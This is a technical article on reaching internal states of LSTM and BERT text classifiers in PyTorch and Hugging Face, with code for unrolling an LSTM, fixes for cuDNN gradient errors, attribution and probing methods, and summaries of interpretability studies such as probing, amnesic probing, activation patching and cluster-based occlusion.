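On an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), `nn.LSTM` normally passes the whole sequence to cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast neural network routines. cuDNN fuses many small operations into a few large ones, and the gate values exist only inside that call. A hook, a function that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen module finishes, cannot reach them because it receives only the module's inputs and outputs, and `nn.LSTM` is one module with the same three outputs as before. PyTorch's developers met the same obstacle in their code for quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision. According to a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.ao.nn.quantizable.modules.rnn*, they recreated the recurrent modules because they needed to break them into building blocks to observe them.

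The solution is to unroll the LSTM, which means running its six equations in an ordinary loop with the trained weights. PyTorch stacks the weights of the input gate, forget gate, cell input (which it calls $g$) and output gate in one matrix, in that order. It also has two bias vectors where the equations have one. The second is there for compatibility with cuDNN, as a comment in PyTorch's source code notes. For one text, one layer and the forward direction, the loop is:

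```python
def unroll(lstm, x, k=0):        # x: one row per word; k: layer number
    W = getattr(lstm, f"weight_ih_l{k}")
    U = getattr(lstm, f"weight_hh_l{k}")
    b = getattr(lstm, f"bias_ih_l{k}") + getattr(lstm, f"bias_hh_l{k}")
    h = c = x.new_zeros(lstm.hidden_size)
    states = []
    for x_t in x:
        i, f, g, o = (W @ x_t + U @ h + b).chunk(4)
        i, f, g, o = i.sigmoid(), f.sigmoid(), g.tanh(), o.sigmoid()
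        c = f * c + i * g
        h = o * c.tanh()
        states.append((i, f, g, o, c, h))
    return states
```

The backward direction uses the weights whose names end in `_reverse` and takes the words in reverse order. The second layer takes the first layer's joined hidden states as `x`. The four blocks all have the same shape, so mixing them up causes no error message. Comparing the loop's top-layer hidden states with `output` can reveal the mistake, because the two should agree up to rounding when dropout is off.

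If only the first layer's hidden states are missing, the user can copy the weights into two single-layer modules and run one after the other, which still uses the fast code. PyTorch's *LSTMCell* computes one time step and returns the next hidden and cell states, so running it in a loop recovers every cell state but not the gate values. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, has a version of this cell written entirely in Python, so a user can add a line that saves the gate values.

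Unrolling also matters for gradients. Suppose a one-directional, single-layer LSTM classifies from the last row of `output`. In PyTorch, the gradient of the label's score with respect to the row at "film" is exactly zero, although the state at "film" does affect the label. The fused call passes that state to later steps internally, and no later computation uses the row in `output`. This zero is an artefact of the software, unlike the zero gradients at BERT's final word vectors, which are genuine. In the unrolled loop, each `h` feeds the next step as an ordinary tensor, so its gradient includes the path through later words.

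Unrolling an LSTM with `LSTMCell` runs the same module several times in one pass. According to Captum's *FAQ*, layer attributions for such a module generally cover only the last run, which in the example would be the step at "good".

### Why LSTM gradients fail in evaluation mode

PyTorch models have a training mode and an evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout sets random entries of some vectors to zero, which discourages the model from relying on a few units. Evaluation mode turns dropout off, so it is the right mode for explaining a prediction. But on a GPU, computing gradients through `nn.LSTM` in evaluation mode raises the error "cudnn RNN backward can only be called in training mode".

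The backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back to the input, needs values from the forward pass. For instance, the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$ along the direct path is the forget gate $f_t$. A forum reply in *Been getting this error RuntimeError* gives the cause: cuDNN does not store its intermediate tensors during evaluation. Several remedies exist:

- Turn cuDNN off. Captum's developers recommend `torch.backends.cudnn.enabled=False`, which applies to the whole program. Another forum reply, in *'model.eval()' vs 'with torch.no_grad()'*, limits the change to one call by wrapping it in `with torch.backends.cudnn.flags(enabled=False):`, and warns of a possible slowdown. The forward pass has to be inside this block. The model still runs on the GPU.
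- Put only the LSTM module in training mode. This turns its dropout back on, as a user with a two-layer model noticed in *Selectively disable LSTM dropout*. Setting the module's `dropout` attribute to 0 fixes that. A single-layer `nn.LSTM` doesn't have the problem, because the module applies dropout only between layers.
- Run the model on the CPU, which works but is slow.
- Use the unrolled loop, which does not call cuDNN's recurrent code at all.

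Leaving the whole model in training mode removes the error but changes the computation. A user who tried this with Captum reported incorrect results in *When should we set torch.backends.cudnn.enabled to false, especially for LSTM?*. With a dropout probability of 0.5, each run sets a different, random set of roughly half the first layer's outputs to zero, so the same sentence gets different attributions each time. Whichever remedy is used, the label probabilities should match those of the deployed model before anyone trusts the attributions.

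### BERT's hidden states and hooks

BERT's layers are separate modules, so its states are much easier to reach. With `output_hidden_states=True`, BERT-base returns one tensor for each of its 13 levels of hidden vectors, as Hugging Face's BERT documentation describes. For the example sentence, each tensor has the shape 1 × 7 × 768. Without the option, the `hidden_states` field is empty, as an example in Hugging Face's *Model outputs* shows.

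The layer numbering is easy to get wrong. `hidden_states[5]` is the output of layer 5, because index 0 holds the starting vectors. But the module `encoder.layer[5]` is the sixth layer, because module indices start at zero, so its output is `hidden_states[6]`. Hugging Face's standard classifier also passes the final [CLS] vector through a linear layer and $\tanh$ before applying the label weights. The base model returns this transformed vector as `pooler_output`, separately from the 13 tensors in `hidden_states`.

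In earlier versions, each model's code collected these tensors. Hugging Face's *model output tracing* describes the newer mechanism, which attaches hooks to the classes a model lists as its layers and attention blocks. If someone replaces a layer with a custom class and the list still names the old one, the hooks never run. The library's loading function updates the list for replacements the user has registered, but anyone who builds a model directly has to call `patch_output_recorders`.

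Users can attach hooks to reach intermediate states that the standard options leave out. A hook on `encoder.layer[5].intermediate` receives the 3,072 expanded entries per token in the sixth layer's feed-forward network, and hooks on the `query`, `key` and `value` modules receive those vectors. A hook can also return a changed tensor, which PyTorch uses in place of the original. An experimenter could use this to overwrite the vector at "was" after layer 5 and observe the effect on the label. Models in PyTorch's compiled JIT format don't support hooks, so Captum's layer attribution doesn't work on them.

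Unlike the rows of the LSTM's `output`, BERT's intermediate hidden states are the tensors the next layer takes as input, so the gradient with respect to `hidden_states[5]` covers the effects through all seven later layers. Evaluation mode causes no error with BERT, and it is just as necessary, because in training mode its default settings apply dropout with probability 0.1 to both hidden vectors and attention weights.

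### Why attention weights may be missing

The option `output_attentions=True` is meant to return 12 tensors, one per layer, each with 12 tables of attention weights per text. Whether BERT can return them depends on the attention implementation. The "eager" implementation computes each table $A$, stores it, and multiplies it by $V$. PyTorch's scaled dot product attention (SDPA) does the whole calculation in one operation and returns only the product $AV$. Hugging Face uses SDPA by default where it is available, from PyTorch 2.1.1 onwards.

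When Hugging Face added SDPA to BERT in version 4 of Transformers, SDPA did not support `output_attentions=True`, according to the documentation. If a user set this option, the library displayed a warning and fell back to the slower eager code. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` avoids relying on this fallback. A user should still check that the model returned the attention tensors and that each row sums to 1.

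Hugging Face's measurements show how much memory storing the attention tables takes. Training BERT on four texts of 512 tokens on an A100 GPU, with two bytes per number, needed a peak of 1,970 MB with eager code and 1,227 MB with SDPA. At 256 tokens, the peaks were 939 MB and 765 MB. One full set of attention tables for four texts takes about 302 MB at 512 tokens and 75 MB at 256. The difference between the two implementations is 2.5 times that amount at 512 tokens and 2.3 times at 256, as one would expect if eager code keeps two or three versions of every table for the backward pass (such as the weights before and after dropout). Eager code was also slower at 512 tokens, taking 0.023 seconds per batch compared with 0.018 for SDPA.

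### Where an attribution can start

Both models receive a text as a list of token numbers, which are positions in a vocabulary. Adding 0.1 to the number for "good" does not produce a slightly different word, so there is no gradient with respect to it. Gradient methods therefore start from the vectors that the model looks up for these numbers. One such method, integrated gradients, averages gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline input to the real one. Captum's `LayerIntegratedGradients` applies this method to the vectors and returns a score for every entry of each token's vector, which the user sums to get one score per token.

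In the LSTM, the natural starting point is the word vector $x_t$. BERT has at least four possible starting points: the word-piece vector, the position vector, the segment vector, and the output of the embedding block. The output is the layer-normalised sum of the other three, and it is also `hidden_states[0]`.

Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* tries both approaches on a BERT model that answers questions by marking the start and end of a passage. The model answered "What is important to us?" with the passage "to include, empower and support humans of all kinds". For the start of the answer, the token "it" scored highest on the word-piece vectors (0.41), and "##power" scored highest on the position vectors (0.50). The tutorial rescales each set of scores to length 1, so the sizes of the scores can't be compared between sets, but the rankings differ.

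The scores also depend on the baseline. The tutorial's baseline keeps the [CLS] and separator tokens and replaces every other token with the padding token, which Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret* describes as one of the most common choices. When the tutorial attributes to the whole embedding output, the baseline has the same positions and segments as the real text, so the scores measure the effect of replacing word pieces, even though the vectors also contain positions. To score positions separately, the tutorial also needs a position baseline, and it gives every token position 0, an input that presumably never occurred in BERT's training.

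BERT's `inputs_embeds` option lets users supply vectors directly, but it replaces only the lookup of word-piece vectors. The model still adds position and segment vectors and normalises the sum. In its layer-by-layer analysis, Captum's tutorial passes the finished embedding output through this option, so the model adds positions twice and normalises twice. The attribution scores therefore describe a somewhat different computation from the one that produced the original answer. Comparing the model's output scores from the two runs would reveal the difference.

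Captum can also check integrated gradients scores, which should add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness, and Captum reports the remaining error as the "convergence delta". If the error is large, using more steps along the path should reduce it. The check only works before the scores are rescaled, because rescaling changes their sum.

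### Padding and packed sequences

Texts in a batch rarely have the same length, so software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. BERT needs an attention mask with 0 at those positions, which stops the other tokens from attending to them. Hugging Face recommends padding on the right, because BERT ties each vector to an absolute position and padding on the left would move "The" to a later one. Even with a correct mask, the hidden-state tensors contain vectors at the padding positions, and anyone who averages over tokens has to remove them first. In a padding-token baseline, the padding tokens stand in for words and should not be masked, so Captum's tutorial sets the whole mask to 1. A mask built automatically from the token numbers would hide most of the baseline from the model.

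An LSTM has no mask, so on a padded text the forward direction continues past "good" into the padding, and the final state is the one after the last padding token. PyTorch solves this with packed sequences, which record each text's true length, so that `h_n` contains the state at the last real word. But `output` is then packed as well, ordered by time step across the batch. For "The film was not good" and "Good film", the rows are in the order The, Good, film, film, was, not, good. Reading the first five rows as the first sentence would assign "Good" and the second text's "film" to the wrong text. The function `pad_packed_sequence` restores the usual layout.

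### From word pieces to words

Captum's tutorial sentence contains "empower", which BERT splits into "em" and "##power". Suppose these pieces have invented scores of 0.10 and 0.30, and the neighbouring word "support", a single piece, has 0.25. Adding the two scores gives "empower" 0.40 and ranks it above "support", but averaging them gives it 0.20 and ranks it below.

For methods with the completeness property, summing is better because it preserves the total. The three pieces add up to 0.65, and so do the two words after summing, but after averaging the total is 0.45. Summing can favour rare words, which tend to have more pieces, and averaging removes that advantage. Both can also hide opposing scores, since pieces with scores of 0.30 and −0.30 give a word score of zero either way. With occlusion, the simplest solution is to remove all the pieces of a word together and measure the effect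 once.

Attention weights need different rules for rows and columns. The weight from another token to "empower" is the sum of the weights in its two columns, while the weights from "empower" are the average of its two rows. Every row then still sums to 1.

### Memory and time

At four bytes per number, storing every state of the two-layer LSTM for a 512-word text takes about 13 MB. BERT-base's hidden states for 512 tokens take 20 MB, and its attention weights take 151 MB. For a batch of 32 texts, the LSTM's states take 0.4 GB, BERT's hidden states take 0.65 GB, and its attention weights take 4.8 GB.

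The main drawback of unrolling the LSTM is the time it takes. A 512-word text needs 2,048 passes through a Python loop to cover both layers in both directions, whereas the standard module needs one call. Processing many texts together reduces the time per text. BERT computes its hidden states anyway, so returning them uses more memory but takes almost no extra time.

Integrated gradients multiplies memory use in both models, because Captum copies the input once for each step of the path. With 50 steps, one text becomes a batch of 50, and one set of BERT's attention tables at 512 tokens takes 7.5 GB in eager code. Captum's `internal_batch_size` option splits this batch into smaller ones, which saves memory but takes longer. An attribution that starts from embeddings doesn't need the attention tables, so SDPA is a better choice there.

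| State | LSTM route | BERT route |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | Output of the word embedding layer | `hidden_states[0]`, or the separate embedding modules |
| Top-layer hidden states | `output` | `last_hidden_state` |
| Lower-layer hidden states | Single-layer modules or unrolling | `output_hidden_states=True` |
| Final cell states | `c_n` | None exist |
| Earlier cell states | Unrolling, by hand or with `LSTMCell` | None exist |
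| Gates | Unrolling by hand | None exist |
| Attention weights | Only if the model adds attention pooling | `output_attentions=True` with eager code |
| Queries, keys, values, feed-forward entries | None exist in the LSTM layers | Hooks on submodules |

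## What information the states hold, and whether the classifier uses it

The usual way to find out what information a hidden vector contains is to train a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the word's hidden vector $h$. A linear probe computes

$$q = \operatorname{softmax}(W_p h + b_p),$$

and training adjusts only $W_p$ and $b_p$, while the model that produced $h$ stays frozen. To look for negation, a researcher would mark every word in many sentences as negated or not, train the probe on the vectors from some of the sentences, and test it on the rest. High accuracy on words like "good" in "The film was not good" would suggest that their vectors contain the information that "not" applies to them.

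The score depends on the probe as well as the vectors. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, probed ELMo, a pre-trained LSTM system, for grammatical errors. A linear probe scored 29.4, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 47.5. They mostly used linear probes because they wanted to know what information is easy to extract.

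A probe's score also has to be compared with a baseline. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, probed both pre-trained BERT and a BERT with random weights. On coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), pre-trained BERT had an F1 score of 95.7 out of 100 and the random network had 89.6, so a score of 90 would be almost no evidence of what BERT had learned. The gap was much larger on classifying the relation between two expressions, where the scores were 79.5 and 39.0.

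### Recurrent networks and Transformers, layer by layer

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) is the cleanest comparison of architectures, though it slightly predates BERT. It covers a two-layer LSTM, a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer Transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network, which computes each vector from a window of neighbouring words. All four were trained on the same news corpus to predict each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it.

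Linear probes for part of speech reached 97.2% to 97.4% on every model, with the highest accuracy at the first layer of the LSTM and the second layer of the Transformer. For phrase structure, the best layers of each model gave an F1 score near 80, compared with 18.1 for GloVe, which assigns a word the same vector in every sentence. The third test used no probe. For each of 904 sentences with a pronoun, Peters and colleagues chose the earlier noun whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's, after subtracting the average vector of the surrounding phrase. At the best layers, which were near the top of every model, this method found the right noun in 52% to 57% of cases, compared with 47% for the best simple rule. Peters and colleagues concluded that all the architectures represent local syntax in the lower layers and longer-range relations in the upper ones.

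In a broader study, Liu and colleagues probed several published models, including BERT, on seventeen tasks. ELMo's first LSTM layer was consistently the best for their probes. In Transformers, the best layer varied by task and was usually near the middle. Averaged over ten tasks, ELMo scored 81.6 and BERT-base 84.1 with their best layers, while GloVe scored 59.9. BERT's lead over ELMo may have little to do with attention, because BERT was trained on about four times as much text. A version of ELMo with a Transformer instead of the LSTM, trained on the same data as the original, scored 81.0.

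They also retrained the output layer that predicts neighbouring words, using one layer's vectors at a time. In the LSTMs, higher layers generally gave better predictions, so the upper layers had specialised in the training task and become less useful for other tasks. The Transformer showed no such steady trend. The top layer of an LSTM classifier might similarly specialise in predicting the label, but these experiments did not include such a classifier.

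### Does syntax come before meaning?

A common rule holds that BERT's early layers contain syntax and its late layers contain meaning. Much of its support comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They trained a series of probes for each of eight tasks, where the probe $P^{(\ell)}$ receives a learned mixture of layers 0 to $\ell$. The gain from adding a layer, and the average layer weighted by these gains, are

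$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \operatorname{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}),\qquad \bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

$\bar{E}$ is the expected layer. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Older language software ran these steps in the same order.

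Their own results showed limits to the rule. Information for the semantic tasks was spread over nearly the whole network, and in the 24-layer BERT-large the largest gains on many tasks came in the first seven layers. Individual sentences often departed from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place and changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic role was clear. The semantic role was therefore settled before the simpler question of what type of name "toronto" was.

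Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the findings but disputed the interpretation. They suspected that the expected layer partly reflects distance, the number of tokens a prediction has to span. In an invented example, the expected layer for short spans is 3 for entity labels and 2 for dependencies, and for long spans it is 5 and 4. Dependencies come earlier at both lengths. But if the test data contain only short entities and long dependencies, the averages are 3 for entity labels and 4 for dependencies, so dependencies appear to come later.

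They found this reversal in BERT-base. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entity labels when both were compared within the same range of lengths, but a higher one when the dependencies spanned at least nine tokens and the names three to five. By varying the lengths, they could put seven tasks in 196 of the 5,040 possible orders. The data therefore still exclude most orders, but a task's position in the ranking depends heavily on which examples are in the dataset.

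In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the original probing studies and concluded that the separation into layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". They used a probe that also accounted for token position, training round and random seed, and found stronger regularities than those related to depth.

*Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (Ghosh, Datta and colleagues, 2026) still uses the rule to justify studying only layer 8, where it treats the length of a token's vector as the token's importance. In one of its two worked examples, "Who is the president of France?", the words' vectors all have lengths between 20.3 and 21.1, and the question mark ranks second. An explanation of a BERT classifier needs a better basis for choosing a layer, such as a test of every layer in that classifier. The rule has even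 less support for LSTMs, because ELMo's first layer did well on both syntactic and semantic tasks.

### Comparing vectors without a probe

Probing needs labelled data and shows only the properties a researcher thought to look for. Another approach compares the vectors directly. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the cosine similarity between vectors of the same word in different sentences. In ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 (a Transformer that reads left to right), this similarity was lower in higher layers, so the vectors there depended more on context. The vectors of words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among those that varied most, although the words' meanings hardly change.

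Raw similarities can mislead because the vectors all point in similar directions. If two random words have an average similarity of 0.99, then a similarity of 0.95 between two uses of "good" is unusually low. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity between random words at each layer.

With this correction, the representations of words in the same sentence became more similar to each other in ELMo's higher layers but less similar in BERT's, with some exceptions such as BERT's layer 12. Even in BERT, they stayed more similar than those of random words. This seems to conflict with the "diffusion of information" in BERT that Goyal and colleagues described. But they studied classifiers, while Ethayarajh studied BERT before fine-tuning and applied the correction, so both findings may be right.

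Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared whole layers between models, including ELMo and BERT. One of their measures, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes two matrices $X$ and $Y$ whose rows are the vectors two layers produce for the same words, after subtracting each column's mean:

$$\operatorname{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}.$$

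The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A second measure takes each unit's strongest correlation with any unit in the other layer and averages these correlations.

Different architectures had fairly similar layers as measured by CKA, but their individual units were very different. For example, suppose one model has two uncorrelated units $a$ and $b$ of equal variance, and another has $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Both pairs contain the same information and their CKA is 1, but no unit in one model has a correlation above 0.71 with a unit in the other. An explanation that refers to "unit 212" therefore applies to only one trained model, while a finding about what a layer contains is more likely to carry over to other models.

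The Transformer version of ELMo was more similar to the LSTM versions than to BERT. It shares its training objective with the LSTM versions and its architecture with BERT, so some apparent differences between LSTMs and BERT probably come from training rather than architecture. Wu and colleagues note that they could not control for differences in training data between model families.

### What fine-tuning changes in BERT

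All these results are for language models not yet trained on a classification task. Merchant and colleagues repeated their probes after fine-tuning BERT on three tasks. The closest to text classification is MNLI, where the model decides from the [CLS] vector whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on the eight probing tasks fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Repeated fine-tuning runs varied by about 0.7 points, so most of these losses are hard to distinguish from noise.

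To find where fine-tuning had changed BERT, one study computed the similarities between pairs of tokens in the original and the fine-tuned model, then correlated the two sets. After training on MNLI, the differences were mainly in the top layers. Training on grammatical parsing changed the model from about layer 5 upwards. Fine-tuning had less effect on the vectors for texts unlike the training data. A layer-by-layer finding from film reviews may therefore not hold when the same classifier processes news.

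Wu and colleagues found the same concentration in the top layers for SST-2. They then froze part of BERT during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the 872 development sentences was 92.43% (806 correct) with nothing frozen, 93.00% (811) with the bottom six layers frozen and 91.97% (802) with the top six frozen. These differences are small enough to be chance. BERT can evidently classify sentiment well with its lower half as pre-training left it. If those layers are frozen, findings about them from the pre-trained model still apply. If the whole model was fine-tuned, it has to be probed again, especially in the upper layers.

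### Why an LSTM trained from scratch may differ

An LSTM classifier often has no pre-training beyond its word vectors, so results for ELMo are a poor guide to its contents. Liu and colleagues trained the same two-layer ELMo design in different ways and averaged its scores over their target tasks:

| Training | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 52.1 | 39.3 | 39.4 |
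| Finding the parts joined by "and" or "or" | 50.2 | 49.9 | 48.4 |
| Detailed grammatical tags | 56.7 | 64.5 | 63.7 |
| Predicting neighbouring words, same small corpus | 66.5 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Predicting neighbouring words, 800 million tokens | 64.4 | 79.1 | 77.7 |

Layer 0 contains the word vectors, before either LSTM layer. LSTM layers with random weights made information harder to extract. LSTM layers trained to predict neighbouring words on the small corpus were no better than the word vectors. Only training on the large corpus produced the layers that the ELMo studies describe.

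Liu and colleagues tried eleven labelled tasks, all with labels for words or pairs of words, and none was sentiment classification. A sentiment classifier is usually trained with a single label for a whole text, which it can predict with less information about grammar. It might learn little more than which words are positive and how negation changes them. Finding out whether its states contain information about parts of speech requires probing that classifier.

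### Information that is present but unused

Even a perfect probe cannot show that the classifier uses what the probe finds. Suppose a hidden vector has two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$, where $h_2$ is 1 for negated words and 0 for all others. If the classifier's score is $2h_1$, a probe can detect negation with 100% accuracy even though the classifier ignores it. Similarly, BERT's final word vectors can contain sentiment but cannot affect the label. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that a probe's failure does not prove that the information is missing. Merchant and colleagues make a similar point about fine-tuned BERT. It keeps its information about syntax, but other researchers found that such models often rely on shortcuts instead.

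A probe may also have learned the task by itself, and control tasks help detect this. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "good" might always have label 17. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, probes of the first layer were slightly more accurate for parts of speech, but probes of the second layer were substantially more selective. Some of the first layer's apparent advantage may therefore come from how easily a probe can identify words there. A selective probe is better evidence that the vectors contain the property, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses it.

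To test use, an experimenter has to change the state and observe the prediction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's vectors. For a linear probe with two classes and a weight vector $w$, the removal step is

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w.$$

Since $w^\top h' = 0$ for every word, this probe can no longer separate the classes. A new probe may find the property in another direction, so the procedure repeats until new probes do no better than guessing. The model then continues from $h'$. If its predictions change more than they do when the same number of random directions are removed, that is evidence that the model used the property. When BERT predicted masked words, how well a probe could extract a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected the predictions.

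Removal deletes only what a linear probe can find, and it can also delete other information. If negated words are mostly in negative reviews, removing the direction for negation may also remove part of the sentiment. The two architectures also need different treatment because the removed information can return by different routes. In an LSTM, removing negation from $h_4$ leaves it in the cell state $c_4$, and the next step can bring it back into $h_5$. In BERT, removing negation from the vector at "good" leaves it at "not" and possibly at other positions, and the next layer can copy it back from there.

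### Single units

Sometimes a single unit appears to be enough to classify sentiment. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. One unit tracked sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value while the model wrote text, the reviews came out positive or negative, which shows that the model used the unit to generate text. Other LSTMs may not have a unit like this, and Wu and colleagues' results on single units suggest caution.

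BERT appears to spread comparable information more widely. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for units that distinguish human writing from AI writing. For each of six AI text generators, they used 7,500 texts, half of them written by humans. They joined the [CLS] vectors of all 12 layers into one vector $z$ with 9,216 entries, then selected a small set of entries using a linear probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They repeated the selection 15 times on different parts of the data and kept the entries selected in at least 12 runs.

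Between 45 and 62 entries per generator, less than 1% of the total, met this standard. A probe limited to them was right in 86.5% to 97.2% of cases, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe on all the entries. For the four generators with instruction tuning, 30% to 36% of the stable entries were in layer 12. For the two without it, the shares were 13.3% and 3.8%. This difference is suggestive at best because the second group has only two generators.

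They then used activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one text into the computation for another. If the prediction changes, the copied part affects it. Copying the selected entries from AI texts into human texts changed the prediction for 1.1% to 8.2% of the human texts, depending on the generator, which was 10 to 16 times the rate for random sets of the same size. Copying them from human texts into AI texts changed the prediction for 0.65% to 5.7% of the AI texts, or 7 to 12 times the random rate. Replacing the selected entries with their average values lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere. The remaining entries contained enough of the same information to make up for the loss.

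Blicharz and Grunwald describe the selected units as sufficient to drive the AI predictions. That seems too strong when at least 91% of the human texts kept their label. The comparison with random sets is also less demanding than it looks. For a linear probe with weights $w$, patching a set $S$ changes the score by

$$\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\big(z_i^{\text{donor}} - z_i^{\text{target}}\big),$$

and the selection had picked entries precisely because they helped a similar probe. In addition, they patched the vector that goes into the probe and left BERT's own computation alone, so a new value in layer 3 had no effect on layer 4. The experiment shows which entries the probe relies on, not how BERT arrives at them.

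### Patching an LSTM state and a BERT position

Patching inside the model can show where a classifier combines "not" and "good", but the two architectures need different experiments. Take "The film was not good" as the target and "The film was very good" as the donor. They have the same number of tokens and differ in one. The effects of some patches follow from the equations alone, whatever the model has learned:

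| State copied from the donor | Effect on the label probabilities |
|---|---|
| LSTM, $h$ and $c$ at "The", "film" or "was" | None |
| LSTM, $h$ and $c$ at "not" or "good" | Exactly the donor's probabilities |
| BERT, layer 0 at "not" | Exactly the donor's probabilities |
| BERT, layers 1 to 11 at "not", "good" or [CLS] | Depends on the trained model |
| BERT, layer 12 at "not" or "good" | None |
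| BERT, layer 0 at "good" or [CLS] | None |
| BERT, layer 12 at [CLS] | Exactly the donor's probabilities |

The LSTM has a single layer, reads in one direction and classifies from its final state. Its first three states are identical for the two sentences, so copying them changes nothing. Once both $h_4$ and $c_4$ come from the donor, the only remaining input is "good", which the sentences share, so the result must match the donor's. The patch replaces everything the LSTM has stored from the words before "good", and its effect shows only where the sentences differ. The effect would be the same in an LSTM that handles negation well and in one that has only learned to associate "not" with negative reviews.

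An LSTM patch has to be smaller to be informative. An experimenter can copy one entry of $c_4$, recompute $h_4$ from it with the original output gate, and then run the model on "good". Repeating this for all 256 units shows which memory cells carry the difference between "not" and "very". In a two-layer LSTM, the experimenter can also learn from copying the state of only one layer. In a bidirectional model, patching the forward direction leaves the target's "not" in the backward states at that word and all earlier ones. In PyTorch, these experiments need the unrolled loop.

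In BERT, copying the vector at one position and layer leaves the other six vectors at that layer unchanged. Patching "not" has its full effect at layer 0 and none at layer 12, and the reverse is true for [CLS]. The effects at the layers in between depend on the model. If the effect at "not" fades around layer 5 while the effect at "good" grows, the negation has probably moved to the vector at "good" by then. If only the effect at [CLS] grows, the model may be collecting the two words separately. Testing every position at every layer from 0 to 12 takes 91 patched runs for this sentence.

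A weak effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret. By layer 6, several vectors may carry the information that the sentence contains "not", so replacing any one of them changes little, even if the classifier depends on the negation. Patching several positions together can test for this, but each added position brings the experiment closer to replacing the whole text, as the full LSTM patch does. Any patch can also combine vectors that never occur together in a normal run, and the model's response to them may not reflect how it processes real sentences.

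## Explanations built from the hidden vectors of words

Patching changes a hidden vector and records the effect on the label. Hidden vectors can also help produce explanations made of words or texts, for example by showing which words in a review the model represents similarly, or which training texts it represents similarly to the review.

### Deleting words in clusters

Occlusion deletes one word at a time, so it can miss words that do the same job. In "a great, wonderful film", deleting "great" may barely change the prediction because "wonderful" is still there. Testing every possible group of words is out of the question, since a text of 99 words has more than $10^{29}$ of them. Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations*, narrow the search by grouping words whose vectors are similar. Their method, T-EBAnO,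 has five steps:

1. Extract one vector per word from the classifier.
2. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most.
3. Cluster the words with K-means, which places $K$ centres among the vectors, assigns each word to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats. Do this for every $K$ from 2 to $\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of words.
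4. Delete each cluster from the text in turn and run the classifier on the rest.
5. Score each cluster by the change in the predicted label's probability.

For a 99-word text, $K$ goes from 2 to 10, so the method deletes 54 clusters in total. The hidden vectors only determine which words to delete together. The scores come from running the classifier on the shortened texts, as in occlusion, so the method has the same problem that these texts may not be meaningful input for the model.

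If the label has probability $p_o$ for the original text and $p_f$ after the deletion, the score is

$$\text{nPIR} = \operatorname{softsign}\!\left[(p_o - p_f)\left(\frac{p_o}{p_f} + \frac{p_f}{p_o}\right)\right],\qquad \operatorname{softsign}(a) = \frac{a}{1+|a|}.$$

The name stands for "normalised perturbation influence relation". The first factor is the occlusion score, the second gives more weight to large relative changes, and softsign keeps the result between −1 and 1. A positive score means the deleted words supported the label.

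Ventura and colleagues call a cluster highly influential if its score is at least 0.5. A label that starts at a probability of 0.99 must fall to about 0.56 to reach that score. With two labels, a cluster can therefore be highly influential without changing the prediction.

Another limit is that deleting words in groups helps when they duplicate each other, but not when they change each other's meaning. In the invented probabilities for "The film was not good", deleting "not" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.10 and gives a score of 0.88. Deleting "not" and "good" together lowers it only to 0.50 and gives a score of 0.49. If K-means puts the two words in one cluster, the negation therefore looks less important than "not" does alone.

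To choose one explanation, T-EBAnO also rewards small clusters. For a cluster of $m$ words it computes

$$\text{FIS} = \max\!\big(0,\; 0.6\,\text{nPIR} + 0.4\,(1 - m/n)\big)$$

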